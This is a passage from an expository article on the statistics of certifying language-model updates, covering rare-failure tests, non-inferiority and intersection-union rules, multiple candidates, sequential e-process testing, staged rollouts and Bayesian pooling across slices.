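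With rare failures, the overlap may be much smaller. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that goes wrong once may go well the next time. Suppose only one request in 1,000 can cause a serious failure, and each version has a 10% chance of failing on such a request. Both versions then have a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. But they fail together on only 1% of the risky requests, so they share a tenth of their failures. Pairing would reduce the 124,000 requests to about 111,000. If the versions shared half their failures, the number would fall to 62,000. Reducing the original number to a hundredth would require them to share 99%. The overlap could be that high for reproducible failures, such as a wrong dose that both versions give every time someone asks about a certain drug. Even then, both versions would give the same result on at least 9,998 of every 10,000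 requests, and the company would have to run and check them all to find the few that differ.

Pairing the results by scenario would not establish a difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 either. In the most favorable case, both models would face the same scenarios, and the 59 in which Opus 5.5 misbehaved would include all of the roughly 56 in which Mythos 5.2 did. The models would then differ in three scenarios, all in favor of Mythos 5.2. If the models were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favor either one, so all three would favor Mythos 5.2 one time in eight, far more often than the usual 5% standard allows.

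### Wang's verification tax

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a related result and summarizes it as "better models are harder to audit". Its theorems concern calibration error, not failure rates. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A model with no calibration error is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. The error can be small for a model that is often wrong and large for one that is nearly always right.

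Let $\varepsilon$ now stand for the model's error rate and $m$ for the number of test answers that someone has checked. Wang shows that, up to constant and logarithmic factors, no method can guarantee an estimate of the calibration error more accurate than

$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3},$$

where $L$ limits how sharply the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. Because of the cube root, halving the uncertainty takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

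Wang also finds a threshold at $m \times \varepsilon \approx 1$, below which no method can detect miscalibration. At the threshold, a test would produce about one error on average. This assumes that the miscalibration is as large as the error rate itself, as when a model claims to be wrong once in 10,000 answers but is wrong twice. In a test of far fewer than 10,000 answers, the model would usually make no errors whether its claim was accurate or overconfident, so the tester could not tell which it was.

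As before, the paradox appears when the required precision shrinks along with the error rate. The number of answers needed then grows as $1/\varepsilon$ to detect miscalibration and as $1/\varepsilon^2$ to estimate it. With $L = 1$ and constant factors ignored, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would require about 10,000 answers to detect a problem and 100 million to measure it. At a fixed precision, both numbers fall as the model improves. With 10,000 answers, the limit on accuracy is about 2.5 percentage points for a model that errs 16% of the time and about 0.2 points for one that errs once in 10,000. The second estimate is more accurate in absolute terms, but its uncertainty is about twenty times the model's error rate.

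A company that counts serious failures can't take its sample sizes from these theorems, because they would usually make the task look harder than it is. For example, Wang's figures for MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions, show that for a model that gets 16% of them wrong, the smallest distinguishable difference is about 0.6 percentage points for accuracy and 2.8 for calibration.

One of Wang's results about groups does apply to failure rates, because it rests on simple counting. If a group makes up 5% of the population and the tester samples from the whole population, certifying the model for that group takes 20 times as many answers, since 19 in 20 come from people outside the group. For a slice that receives 1% of an assistant's traffic, the 124,000 requests per version would become 12.4 million. The company can avoid the extra requests by sampling only from the slice, provided it can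 recognize which requests belong there.

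## The view that a tolerance and a fallback make it certifiable

Zhang and colleagues accept that testing is expensive and never conclusive, but hold that a company can still certify its updates if it sets its tolerances beforehand and keeps the incumbent whenever the data do not rule out a decline larger than those tolerances allow. When data are scarce, the company keeps the incumbent more often, but the guarantee of at most 5% false releases still holds.

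The fallback works because the incumbent's change $D_s$ relative to itself is zero in every slice by definition, which is within any tolerance, so nobody has to test it. Language models complicate this slightly, since the incumbent can answer the same question differently on a second run and get a different score. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise reusing its recorded answers.

This reasoning applies only to claims about change. The company with the 40-slice assistant has also set an absolute limit of one serious failure per 10,000 uses, and its incumbent may already exceed that. If the incumbent's rate is three serious failures per 10,000 uses and the candidate's is two, a strict test of the limit would almost always reject the candidate and leave users with the worse version.

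### No harm detected, and harm ruled out

Suppose a test in one slice gives an estimated change $\hat D$ with standard error $\sigma$, and let $z$ be 1.645, the value for 95% confidence. The company could use any of these rules:

| Rule | Release the candidate if |
|---|---|
| Point estimate | $\hat D \ge -\varepsilon$ |
| No detected harm | $\hat D + z\sigma \ge -\varepsilon$ |
| Non-inferiority | $\hat D - z\sigma \ge -\varepsilon$ |

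In the invented test on 400 Swahili requests, the estimated change was −2 points, with a lower bound of −4.3 and an upper bound of +0.3. With a tolerance of one point, the point-estimate rule rejects the candidate because −2 is below −1, and the non-inferiority rule rejects it because the lower bound is also below −1. The no-detected-harm rule releases it because the upper bound is above −1.

Having less data makes the no-detected-harm rule easier to pass. Zhang and colleagues consider a candidate that is really 20 points worse, with a tolerance of 5 points and a standard error of 10. The no-detected-harm rule releases it 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority rule 0.08% of the time. With a quarter of the data, the standard error doubles to 20 points, and the rates rise to about 81% and 0.8%. The non-inferiority rate cannot exceed 5%, however little data there is. The FDA, the American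 drug regulator, warns of the same problem in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), pointing out that a trial may fail to find an effect simply because the trial was too small.

Adding slices makes the no-detected-harm rule even worse. A company that runs 32 separate tests for harm, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, risks blocking many harmless updates. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% by 32, but each test then blocks an update only on much stronger evidence, so harmful updates also pass more easily.

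Zhang and colleagues simulated this with a tolerance of 2 points and 512 test examples per slice. Their harmful candidate loses 2.2 points in one slice and gains 8 in each of the others. They ran each setting 20,000 times and counted how often each rule released it:

| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
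| Non-inferiority (exact test) | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

This candidate exceeds the tolerance by only 0.2 points, which few users would notice, so the 99.7% is less serious than it looks. But the rule is also poor at stopping larger declines. With 32 slices, it would release a candidate that lost 4 points in one slice, twice the tolerance, about three-quarters of the time. The non-inferiority test would almost never release that candidate.

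### Why 40 slices do not need a stricter test

To apply the non-inferiority rule to many slices at once, Zhang and colleagues use an intersection-union test. It works like this for a single candidate that the company has stopped changing:

1. In each slice, start from the assumption that the candidate is too bad to release, meaning that its decline is at least as large as the tolerance.
2. Calculate how likely a result at least as good as the observed one would be if the decline exactly equaled the tolerance. This is the slice's p-value, $p_s$.
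3. Find the largest of the 40 p-values, which belongs to the slice with the weakest evidence.
4. Release the candidate if that p-value is at most 5%. Otherwise keep the incumbent.

The name "intersection-union test" comes from set theory. A candidate is bad if it is bad in any of the 40 slices, which is a union, and it passes only if it passes in every slice, which is an intersection. *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) discusses the test for trials that check whether two versions of a drug behave alike in the body.

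The company can use the full 5% in each slice for the same reason as with the zero-failure test. A bad candidate is released only if it passes in a slice where its decline exceeds the tolerance, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other 39 tests can block the release but cannot make it more likely. The argument does not require the slices to be independent.

The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, is for situations in which one success is enough. The FDA describes both this situation and the one in which every test must succeed. If a drug counts as effective when it improves any one of ten independent outcomes, and each test has a 2.5% error rate, a useless drug has about a 22% chance of succeeding. If the drug must improve every outcome, no correction is necessary because there is only one way to succeed. One of the FDA's examples, a combination vaccine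 that has to work against each disease it targets, is similar to the problem of slices.

Some people have suggested going further and relaxing the individual tests, since a useless drug is unlikely to pass several of them. For the company, this would guard against a candidate that is bad in every slice, but not against one that is bad in a single slice. Suppose each test passes a slice that is just bad enough that it should fail 93% of the time. A candidate with 40 such slices would pass 40 independent tests only 5% of the time, but a candidate with one such slice and 39 excellent ones would pass about 93% of the time. The FDA calls a much smaller relaxation, from 5% to 6% or 7%, "not acceptable", because it weakens the evidence on each outcome.

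*RubricWorld* makes the opposite error and is too strict. Its procedure accepts a change to the grading instructions only if the change meets every requirement, yet it also divides the permitted error among the requirements. That division makes sense for reporting confidence bounds that must all hold at once, but for a single decision to accept or reject, it only makes good changes harder to accept. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a safe candidate that gained one point in each of eight slices passed 69% of the time without the division and 16% with it.

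### Why power still falls

As with the zero-failure test, every added slice gives a good candidate another chance to fail by bad luck. Because of this loss of power, the FDA advises drug companies to think carefully before requiring success on more than two outcomes. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with their safe candidate:

| Examples per slice | Passes with 1 slice | With 8 slices | With 32 slices |
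|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 48% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 512 | 96% | 69% | 24% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that chance errors are independent across slices. When Zhang and colleagues made the chance error the same in all 32 slices, the safe candidate passed 96% of the time with 512 examples per slice, up from 24%, while false releases stayed below 3%. A company might get part of this benefit by translating one set of questions into all eight of its languages, if the two versions of the system then tend to differ on the same questions in each language.

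To calculate how much data is enough, Zhang and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample is likely to stray from the true average. It requires only that the observations are independent and stay within a known range. If each version scores between 0 and 1, the difference between them lies between −1 and 1, a range of width $W = 2$. After $n$ paired examples in a slice, the lower bound on the change is

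$$L_s = \hat D_s - W\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

The candidate passes if this is at least $-\varepsilon_s$ in every slice. How easily it passes depends on its slack, $\gamma = D_s + \varepsilon_s$, which is the distance between its true change and the largest decline allowed. For $K$ slices and power $1-\beta$, a sufficient number of examples in each slice is

$$n \ge \frac{W^2}{2\gamma^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)}+\sqrt{\ln(K/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

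The first square root comes from the limit on false releases, and the second comes from the power requirement. Only the second contains $K$, because the permitted 20% chance of rejecting a good candidate has to cover an unlucky result in any slice.

Take a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent and a tolerance of 2 points, so that the slack is 0.02 everywhere. With $\alpha$ at 5% and power at 80%, one slice needs

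$$5{,}000 \times (1.731 + 1.269)^2 \approx 45{,}000$$

paired examples. With 40 slices, the second square root grows from 1.269 to 2.302, and each slice needs about 81,000, or 3.25 million in all. The number per slice less than doubles because $K$ appears inside a logarithm. Slack matters much more. If the candidate were really one point worse than the incumbent, its slack would be halved and all these numbers would quadruple.

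The formula gives a number of questions that is certainly enough but may be far more than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which the versions disagree on every question. If they disagree on only 6%, the normal approximation for paired tests gives about 930 questions for one slice, or about 2,600 per slice for 40 independent slices. But the 5% limit on false releases then holds only approximately. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) defends such approximations as reasonable when data are scarce and points out that high-risk medical research relies on them. Zhang and colleagues do not count a normal approximation as a strict guarantee, and instead suggest exact tests or other valid bounds that account for how much the scores vary.

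### Rare failures need a different tolerance

A tolerance of 2 points provides no protection against serious failures that occur once in 10,000 uses. If the score records only whether a serious failure happened, a rise from 1 to 201 failures per 10,000 uses lowers it by exactly 2 points, which is within the tolerance. The company needs a separate score for serious failures, with its own tolerance.

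Hoeffding's inequality is poorly suited to that score. With a slack of 0.0001, it requires about 1.8 billion paired requests in a single slice. An exact test, such as the zero-failure test, needs far fewer because it uses the fact that failures are rare. Running the zero-failure test in every slice is itself an intersection-union test.

The company therefore still needs 29,956 clean requests in each slice. For failures this rare, Zhang and colleagues mainly add a clear rule for what to do when the evidence is insufficient.

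### Choosing among many candidates

So far the company has had a single candidate. In practice developers produce many, by training for longer, changing the data or blending the old and new models. If they test 100 bad candidates and release any that passes, the 5% limit no longer holds. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the chance of at least one false pass among $N$ independent tests as

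$$1-(1-\delta)^N,$$

where $\delta$ is the error rate of each test. For 100 tests at 5%, that is 99.4%.

Zhang and colleagues simulated such a search with 100 candidates, each slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. Releasing any candidate that passed led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. This division, called the Bonferroni correction, is meant for cases like this one, where one lucky pass among the candidates is enough for a release. A company with 100 candidates and 40 slices should therefore divide by 100, not by 4,000.

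A less demanding solution is to rank the candidates before looking at the test data, test them in that order at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. The company can then release a bad candidate only if the first bad one in the list passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The drawback is that one unlucky failure near the top ends the search, even if better candidates come later.

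Zhang and colleagues take both methods from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), a general procedure for adjusting a model after training. For each candidate setting, such as how confident an image classifier must be before it labels an object, the procedure tests the hypothesis that the error rate is too high. It keeps only the settings for which it rejects that hypothesis. If a setting has to satisfy several limits, the procedure uses the largest p-value, as in the intersection-union test. If it finds no setting that meets the limits, it returns none. Zhang and colleagues replace the fixed limits with a comparison against the incumbent and return the incumbent when nothing qualifies.

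A procedure with a strict guarantee need not be much more conservative than its stated error rate requires. In one experiment on image recognition, Angelopoulos and colleagues allowed a 10% chance of exceeding their limits, and the procedure exceeded them in 10% of trials. The approach may still miss some safe settings, as Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) acknowledge in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*.

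The simplest solution is to search on one set of data and test the winner on another. This is the basis of Seldonian algorithms, which are training methods that return a model with unacceptable behavior no more often than the user allows. In an example in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, the algorithm uses 20% of the data to choose a model and the other 80% for a safety test. If the model fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the user can go back to whatever was in place before. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but cannot regulate one produced by another algorithm. The release test of Zhang and colleagues does not depend on how the candidate was made, so a company could also apply it to a supplier's model.

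Searching and testing have to stay separate even after a candidate fails. If it fails on Swahili medical questions, the developers will naturally want to fix the problem and try again. Retesting on the same data makes the test part of the search, so Zhang and colleagues require either new data or a valid plan for repeated testing that the company made in advance. Even if every release passes, declines that are each within tolerance can add up over many releases.

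### A test that nearly always refuses

Critics can fairly ask whether a test that rarely passes anything is worth running. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* concedes that an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" meets the definition of a Seldonian algorithm. It answers that designers should also score algorithms on usefulness, where this one would do badly. Scoring usefulness is sensible, but it does not supply the data that a more useful algorithm would need.

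The only experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained real models supports the critics. They used 1,797 images of handwritten digits, treated each digit as a slice and set a tolerance of 3 points. In five runs they continued training a small neural network on only the digits 0 to 4, which cut its accuracy from 94.8% to 73.0%. They then blended the old and new networks and proposed the most promising blend. In another five runs they continued training on all ten digits, which raised accuracy to 95.9%, and again proposed a blend. The test rejected the proposed blend in all ten runs, so the incumbent network remained in place.

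The result was certain in advance because, with about 36 test images per digit, the Hoeffding bound allows for an error of 41 points. To pass, a candidate would have had to improve by about 38 points on a digit on which the incumbent was usually already more than 90% accurate, so even a perfect network would have failed. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the allowance for error would fall below 3 points only with about 6,658 images per digit. A test based on the zero-failure bound would need just 99 images per digit, if none of them was a negative flip. That test would also have failed with 36 images, because even with no negative flips it could not have ruled out a decline of 8 points.

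Their simulations also show a more serious problem, which they do not discuss. With eight slices and 128 examples in each, the test released the harmful candidate 3.1% of the time and the safe one 0.4% of the time. The harmful candidate needed a lucky sample in only one slice, because its gains in the others were large enough to pass easily. The safe candidate's gains were small, so it needed lucky samples in all eight. The procedure stayed within its 5% limit on false releases, yet someone who considered the two candidates equally likely beforehand should conclude from a release that the candidate was probably the harmful one. With 2,048 examples in each slice, the test released the harmful candidate 1.7% of the time and the safe one 100% of the time. A company that reports its limit on false releases should therefore also report the test's power.

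Improvements do pass such tests when there is enough data for the tolerance. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019) used a Seldonian algorithm to adjust insulin doses in a detailed simulation of type 1 diabetes. The algorithm could change the treatment only if the data showed, with high confidence, that low blood sugar would not become more common. It found improved treatments with one to five months of data, and in 200 trials it never made low blood sugar more common. An otherwise similar algorithm without the safety test often did, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. This problem was easier than the company's because it had one requirement instead of 40 and its outcome could be measured every day.

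*RubricWorld* applies the procedure to a language model, GPT-5 mini, that grades essays. The procedure accepted enough changes to the grading instructions to raise agreement with human graders from 13.6 to 45.1 on a 100-point scale. Accepting changes on their observed results alone gave slightly better agreement, 46.0, but made 7.8% of the previously correct decisions wrong, compared with 3.2% under the stricter test. However, the tolerance was 8%, 800 times the company's limit on serious failures.

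Even a correct refusal can have drawbacks. A test with a slice for simulated conversations about self-harm and a tolerance of one point would have rejected OpenAI's August update of ChatGPT and kept GPT-5.5 Instant in service, although GPT-5.5 Instant made factual errors more often than the update. A company also needs access to the incumbent to fall back on it, and a supplier that controls the model may end that access.

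## The view that sequential testing makes it affordable

So far the company has chosen the size of each test in advance and looked at the results only at the end. This wastes effort when the first few hundred requests already show that a candidate is bad. Sequential testing, which Balachandran favors, avoids this waste by checking results as they come in. But it requires a special kind of test, because checking an ordinary one repeatedly makes errors much more common.

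### Why repeated looks spoil an ordinary test

A test at the 5% level, run once, has a 5% chance of a false positive. Each further look at the growing data raises that chance. If five looks used separate data, the probability of at least one false positive would be $1-0.95^5$, or 23%. Successive looks share most of their data, so the increase is smaller, but Spotify's guide to the *peeking problem* puts the true error rate after five looks at about 14%.

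If there is no limit on how many times a standard test is repeated as data accumulate, a false positive is practically inevitable. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings about this back to the 1940s, but also cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe developers at Netflix repeating tests designed to be used once, to catch faults early. Lindon and colleagues simulated this practice by comparing two identical streams of data after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. In 100 simulations, two standard tests raised 64 and 57 false alarms, while a sequential test raised none.

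False positives block good updates when the company is looking for harm, but release bad ones when it is checking whether a candidate has passed. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, discuss a nuclear reactor's protection software, which had to complete 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. One proposal was to fix any fault that appeared and restart the same test. Littlewood and Wright objected that any system would eventually pass, even if nobody fixed anything.

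Under this rule, a failure lengthens the whole test, to about 6,635 trials with one failure and about 8,400 with two. The rule is Bayesian, so when a system passes, an observer with a particular prior can be 99% sure that it meets its limit. This does not cap a bad system's chance of release at 1%. If the repairs achieved nothing and the system stayed exactly at its limit, it would have about a 2.4% chance of passing by the time it had failed three times.

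### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a test that allows for continuous checking. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, called it the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two specific hypotheses by asking how much more probable the data are under one than under the other. For one slice of the assistant, the hypotheses could be that the candidate fails once in 10,000 uses, which is the limit, or once in 100,000. The test then works like this:

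1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After each clean request, multiply the ratio by $0.99999/0.9999$, or about 1.00009.
3. After each serious failure, multiply it by $0.00001/0.0001$, or 0.1.
4. Pass the slice if the ratio reaches an upper bound, reject the candidate if it falls to a lower bound, and otherwise test another request.

Wald's formulas for the bounds are $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ and $\beta/(1-\alpha)$. With a 5% error rate and 80% power, they give 16 and 0.21. These approximations are slightly off here because a single failure can carry the ratio far below the lower bound, so a candidate at the limit would pass 5.6% of the time instead of 5%. An upper bound of $1/\alpha$, or 20, always keeps the error rate within 5%.

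With that bound, a slice without failures passes after about 33,300 requests. Each failure divides the ratio by ten, and the candidate needs about 25,600 more failure-free requests to recover. The table assumes that the company gives up when the ratio falls below one fifth, which happens if a failure occurs in the first 7,700 requests.

| Candidate's failure rate | Average requests in one slice | Passes the slice |
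|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | practically never |
| 1 in 10,000 (at the limit) | 14,900 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 36,700 | 89% |
| 1 in 1 million | 33,700 | 99% |

A fixed test of similar power would use about 47,400 requests and allow one failure. The sequential test uses about a fifth fewer requests when the candidate is ten times safer than the limit, and over two-thirds fewer when the candidate is at the limit. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average when one of the two hypotheses is exactly true.

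### A gambler betting against the claim

An e-process extends this idea to cases where nobody has decided beforehand when to stop. Ramdas and colleagues explain it as a game. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the candidate's failure rate is at the limit or above. Before each request, the gambler stakes everything on a ticket that multiplies the money by 1.00009 if the request goes well and by 0.1 if it ends in a serious failure. If the failure rate is exactly at the limit, the average payoff per dollar is

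$$0.9999 \times \frac{0.99999}{0.9999} + 0.0001 \times 0.1 = 1.$$

The bet is then fair, and if the failure rate is higher, the gambler loses on average. Getting rich is therefore evidence against the claim, and the gambler's fortune is the same number as Wald's ratio. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 gives the strength of that evidence:

$$P(\text{the fortune ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha.$$

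Suppose the gambler plans to quit on reaching 20 dollars. If that happened more than 5% of the time, the gambler would leave with more, on average, than the one dollar they started with, which is impossible in a fair game. Ville's inequality covers the whole game, however long it lasts, so the 5% limit holds no matter how often anyone checks.

An e-process is a running score that is never negative and whose expected value, if the claim under test is true, is at most 1 no matter when the company stops testing. Wald's original test requires the company to fix its stopping rule beforehand, but with an e-process the company can stop when the budget runs out and resume next month from the same score.

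Any fair bet gives a valid test, but a poorly chosen bet gives a weak one. A candidate that fails once in 20,000 uses meets the limit, but the bet above is unlikely to show this. Between failures, 20,000 clean requests multiply the fortune by about six, and then a failure divides it by ten. A bet designed for that failure rate would reach 20 dollars after about 195,000 requests on average. A gambler who does not know the rate can split the money equally between the two bets. The half on the right bet can reach 20 dollars by itself if it grows 40-fold, so the average rises to at most 240,000 requests for this candidate. For a candidate that fails once in 100,000 uses, the average rises from 44,700 to at most 55,100.

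The 44,700 is higher than the 36,700 in the table because this gambler keeps betting until the slice passes. This also means that a candidate ten times safer than the limit is certain to pass eventually in every slice. Testing all 40 slices would take about 1.8 million requests on average, compared with 3.7 million for the fixed test that allows four failures per slice. The company would also see about 18 serious failures before the release instead of 37. However, an unlucky slice can take longer than in the fixed test. One with four failures needs about 135,600 requests instead of 91,500. Since a bad candidate could stay on test forever, the company also needs to set a maximum number of requests. Stopping there and keeping the incumbent does not increase false releases, but it rejects some good candidates.

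Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI systems. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to evaluate language models on selected questions, and Farzaneh and Simeone describe using them to choose a model's settings with fewer labeled examples.

### What stopping early cannot save

No sequential method can certify a slice after only a few thousand clean requests, because a candidate just over the limit $\varepsilon$ would produce the same clean record too often by luck. The minimum is the same as for the zero-failure test, about $\ln(1/\alpha)/\varepsilon$ clean requests, or 29,956 for the company. This minimum applies to every stopping rule that relies only on randomly drawn requests and keeps the 5% guarantee. The gambler could reach 20 dollars at exactly that point by betting that the candidate never fails, but one failure would then wipe out the fortune. Ramdas and colleagues call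 this "betting the farm" and advise against it, because no amount of later evidence can help a gambler with no money. A gambler who bets more cautiously can recover from a failure, but needs 33,300 clean requests instead of 29,956.

So sequential testing reduces the number of requests mostly for bad candidates. Even the zero-failure test can take fewer requests if the company stops at the first serious failure. Suppose it cycles through the 40 slices, testing one request from each in turn. A candidate at the limit in every slice will fail after about 10,000 requests on average, which is less than 1% of the planned 1.2 million. If the candidate is at the limit in only one slice and never fails in the others, the test takes about 380,000 requests on average. A candidate that never fails still needs the full 1.2 million.

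*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, studies tests meant to show that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as helping to build a weapon, more often than some threshold. Wald's method gave the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability was truly absent. But a model that truly lacks the capability produces only clean trials, and the test still needs the full minimum number of those. The 40% saving must therefore be relative to a fixed test longer than the minimum. In the running example, the sequential test's 33,300 requests are 47% fewer than the 63,000 of a fixed test that allows two failures, and 11% more than the zero-failure test requires.

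Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their calculations to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones were too small to support the policy claims that accompanied them. Even with sequential testing, those evaluations would need more trials to support the claims.

### Watching an update as it reaches users

Software companies already use sequential tests when they release updates gradually. Netflix gives a new version of its app to a small random group of users and compares them with a control group on the old version, a practice called canary testing. Lindon and colleagues report that a sequential test took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and 65 seconds in another case to detect that videos were taking longer to start. Netflix's earlier tests would have taken 30 minutes or more.

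Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe a similar system at Uber. In their example, a new feature goes to 1% of users on the first day, then to 5%, 20%, 50% and everyone. A variant of Wald's test monitors measures such as app crashes and successful logins. If it raises an alarm, the developers or the system can turn the feature off. Otherwise the rollout continues, so this is again the no-detected-harm rule, which is weak when data are scarce. One version of Uber's system addresses this weakness by waiting until the test has enough power to detect a decline of a chosen size. Netflix's test goes further and can end with a positive finding that any difference is smaller than a tolerance.

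These systems are fast because they monitor frequent events, such as people starting videos and opening apps. Serious failures of the assistant are much rarer. In a slice with a million uses a month, Uber's example schedule would expose only about 25,300 uses to the candidate before the last day, when everyone gets it. Even with no failures, that is too few to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Keeping the rollout at 1% until the slice had enough failure-free uses would take three months. In a live rollout, unlike a test before release, each failure that contributes to an alarm has already happened to a user.

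### Forty alarms at once

The slices have to share the error budget after release, though not before it, because an alarm in any one slice is enough to withdraw the candidate. If each of 40 independent alarms had a 5% chance of going off falsely, a harmless candidate would have an 87% chance of setting off at least one.

*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) describes the standard way to share the budget, which is to run a separate bet in each of $k$ slices and raise the threshold from $1/\alpha$ to $k/\alpha$. For 40 slices, the threshold rises from 20 to 800. Because fortunes grow by multiplication, the wait depends on the logarithm of the threshold, so it only slightly more than doubles. When failures are rare, the longer wait can still mean harm to more users. Suppose the gambler now bets that a slice fails once in 1,000 uses, ten times the limit. Each failure multiplies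 the fortune by 10, and each clean use reduces it by about 0.09%. At a threshold of 20, two failures in the first 1,790 uses raise an alarm. A threshold of 800 requires three failures in the first 250 uses or four in the first 2,800.

Comparing each fortune separately with the higher threshold wastes evidence when many slices get slightly worse together. Ramdas and colleagues point out that an average of several e-values is also a valid e-value, even if they depend on one another. The company could therefore raise an alarm when the average of the 40 fortunes reaches 20. This never happens later than the first fortune reaching 800, and it can happen much earlier if several grow at once. If the slices are independent, the company can instead multiply the fortunes, and 40 fortunes of 1.10 dollars give a product of about 45. Either method shows only that at least one slice has got worse, without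 identifying which.

A fault that appears months after release is also harder to detect, because a gambler betting on failures will have lost nearly everything by then. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) handles this by starting a new bet at every observation, so winnings after a late change do not have to make up for earlier losses. It then applies a multiple-testing rule to all the slices at each moment.

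### When the data break the rules of the game

Ville's inequality holds only if the bets are fair under the claim being tested, and live data can violate that condition. One user may open an app many times, so the sessions are not independent. Zhao and colleagues checked Uber's test by randomly splitting users into two groups that got the same version, so every alarm was false. The test raised too many alarms when it ignored the dependence between sessions. After they corrected for each user's repeated sessions, the false-alarm rate fell below 5%, even with hourly tests for a week.

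*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) reports a much worse failure. The forecasting system predicted quantities such as electricity use, traffic and weather, and corrected itself as new data came in. A betting-based monitor tracked the forecast errors and was supposed to raise an alarm only when their pattern changed. If the errors had been exchangeable (every order equally likely), at most about 7 of the 135 runs should have produced an alarm, but all 135 did. Switching to a detector that keeps starting new bets did not help.

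Some of those alarms may have reflected real changes in weather and traffic, so Han and Qu also ran the whole system on artificial data whose underlying pattern never changed. It still raised alarms in all 60 runs. When they gave the same monitor independent random numbers, it raised alarms in at most 1 of 60 runs. The betting method worked as intended, but the errors of a system that keeps correcting itself depend on one another. Each alarm also made the system adjust more aggressively. During one episode in the weather data, this raised one forecasting model's error to 12 times its level without the monitor and made two other models break down completely.

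The study covers one monitor on forecasting systems, not comparisons between versions of an assistant. A company can avoid much of the problem before release by drawing its test requests at random. After release, control groups like those at Netflix and Uber also help, because a busy weekend affects both versions. The monitor in the study had no control group. Han and Qu recommend running any monitor on data where nothing has changed and counting the false alarms.

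Dependence between requests can lead a company to release a candidate it should have rejected, which is a more dangerous error than a false alarm. Suppose requests come in batches of 50 about the same document, and the candidate handles either all of a batch safely or none of it. Then 29,956 requests contain only about 600 independent trials, and a candidate with a failure rate at the limit would have no failures 94% of the time, instead of the 5% expected if all the requests were independent.

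## The view that slices can share evidence

The methods described so far evaluate each of the 40 slices using only its own requests. Supporters of Bayesian methods consider this wasteful because the same model, with the same training and safeguards, answers the requests in every slice. Good results on medical questions in German should therefore raise confidence about medical questions in Swahili, at least a little.

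Whether the candidate passes can depend on how much good results in one slice should raise confidence in the others. Suppose the company tests 1,000 requests in each of 40 slices and sees no serious failures. With no pooling, it treats the slices as unrelated, and the upper limit on the failure rate in each slice remains thirty times the allowed rate. With complete pooling, it assumes that all slices have the same failure rate. The 40,000 requests then form one sample, the upper limit falls to 0.75 per 10,000, and every slice passes. Partial pooling assumes that the slices are similar but not identical.

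### How partial pooling works

For counts of failures, the usual choice is the beta-binomial model. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, write it in terms of success rates. For failure rates it becomes

$$x_s \sim \text{Binomial}(n_s, p_s), \qquad p_s \sim \text{Beta}\big(\mu\nu,\ (1-\mu)\nu\big).$$

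The first part describes the test: slice $s$ has an unknown failure rate $p_s$ and produces $x_s$ failures in $n_s$ requests. The second part describes the family that the slices belong to. Their failure rates average $\mu$, and the larger $\nu$ is, the more closely they cluster around that average. After the test, the estimate for a slice is

$$\frac{\mu\nu + x_s}{\nu + n_s} = \frac{\nu}{\nu+n_s}\,\mu + \frac{n_s}{\nu+n_s}\cdot\frac{x_s}{n_s},$$

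a weighted average of the family's rate and the slice's own. Statisticians call the pull toward the family's rate shrinkage. It works as if the company had already run $\nu$ trials in the slice and seen failures at the rate $\mu$, so a slice with few requests moves a long way and a slice with many hardly moves.

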